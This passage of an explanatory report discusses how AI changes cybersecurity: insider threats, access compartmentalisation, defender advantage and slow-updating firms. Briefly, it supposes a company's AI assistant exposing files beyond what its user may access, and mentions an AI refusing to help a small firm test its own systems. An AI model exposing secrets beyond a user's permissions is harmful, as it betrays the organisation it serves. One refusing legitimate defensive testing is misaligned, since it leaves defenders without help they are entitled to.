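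**Defenders should reconsider what one insider could do.** RAND's SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 includes them alongside outside criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. Before AI, outside groups had the skill to get round technical controls but no access, and employees with access often lacked that skill. An employee with a capable AI agent could have both.

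AI can also help an insider work out what to steal. A dishonest accountant who copied a company's technical files would once have needed an engineer to identify the valuable ones. An AI system can now do that, and if the company's own AI assistant has broad access, the accountant may be able to ask it to find the valuable files.

The main defence is to limit what any one person can access. RAND's SL3 reduces the number of people with access to a model's files and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation (dividing secrets so that few people know all of them) the central principle for protecting ideas about how to build AI. An AI assistant needs the same access limits as the employee using it, or it will expose secrets the employee isn't meant to know. For its automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls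 that would restrain even an AI company's chief executive. These measures make collaboration harder because people can't see each other's work.

### Do defenders gain as much?

AI also helps defenders. It can find flaws before attackers do, write fixes and monitor networks overnight. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong hacking abilities become widely available.

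AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to organisations that secure the most critical software. Since October 2026 it has offered three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks. This favours organisations that already have a security team. A small company without one may face attackers who use an unrestricted open-weight model, while its own AI refuses to help test its systems.

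Defenders may also have little time to prepare. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier thinks that restrictions and monitoring by the large AI companies could give them "a few months at best", because smaller open models lack these safeguards. He considers groups of these models as good as the leading ones, a stronger claim than AISI's tests support. But even the gap AISI measured between open and leading models is less than a year, which may be enough time to fix a widely used program, but not to replace a factory's old control system.

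Equal gains can help attackers or defenders more, depending on where both start. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker can use 9 flaws if each side finds 10% of them, 25 if each finds 50%, and 9 again if each finds 90%.

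| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

At first, better searching helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all the flaws and the attacker runs out. New flaws appear as real software changes, but a company that uses AI to check every change might stay near the bottom of the table. A company that doesn't invest never gets there, and if the attacker finds 99% of the flaws while the company still finds only 1%, a break-in is almost certain.

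### Organisations that are slow to update

Another objection is that basic security still stops most attacks. Good evidence supports this, including the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. Schneier notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, recently responded to AI by repeating, with more urgency, advice that security professionals have given for decades.

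Basic security measures protect only the organisations that take them. According to UK government figures cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

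The paper calls companies like these "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software and have few security staff. Because attackers were scarce, neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble, though it looked better than it was because customers bear much of the harm when a company loses their data. Such companies generally raise their security spending only after a successful attack.

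AI makes the gamble worse by increasing the number of attacks and giving companies less time to install updates. Research cited in the paper found that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, so a company that installed updates within 14 days would usually have finished before an exploit existed. If AI cuts the three weeks to one day, that company would be exposed for up to 13 days. A company that takes 60 days to install updates would be exposed for 59 days instead of about 39.

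Faster exploits remove the safety margin of companies that update promptly, while the larger number of attacks matters most to companies that were already exposed. This is why *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that slow organisations will need to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do.

The objection about basic security is also weak for organisations with something unusually valuable to protect. Both Astra models got through the stronger controls on AISI's Zero Energy network, where no security team was responding. Besides good basic security, these organisations need people or AI systems that can notice an intruder and act quickly.

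Most slow organisations can't hire such people, but they could hand more of the work to outside providers. RAND recommends modern platforms, cloud providers and existing security products for its lowest security level, because an organisation that builds its own protections on a small budget is likely to add new flaws. A provider that updates its software for every customer at once removes the delay. But it also becomes a more valuable target, because one break-in can expose many customers, as in the suspected ShinyHunters theft from a software company.
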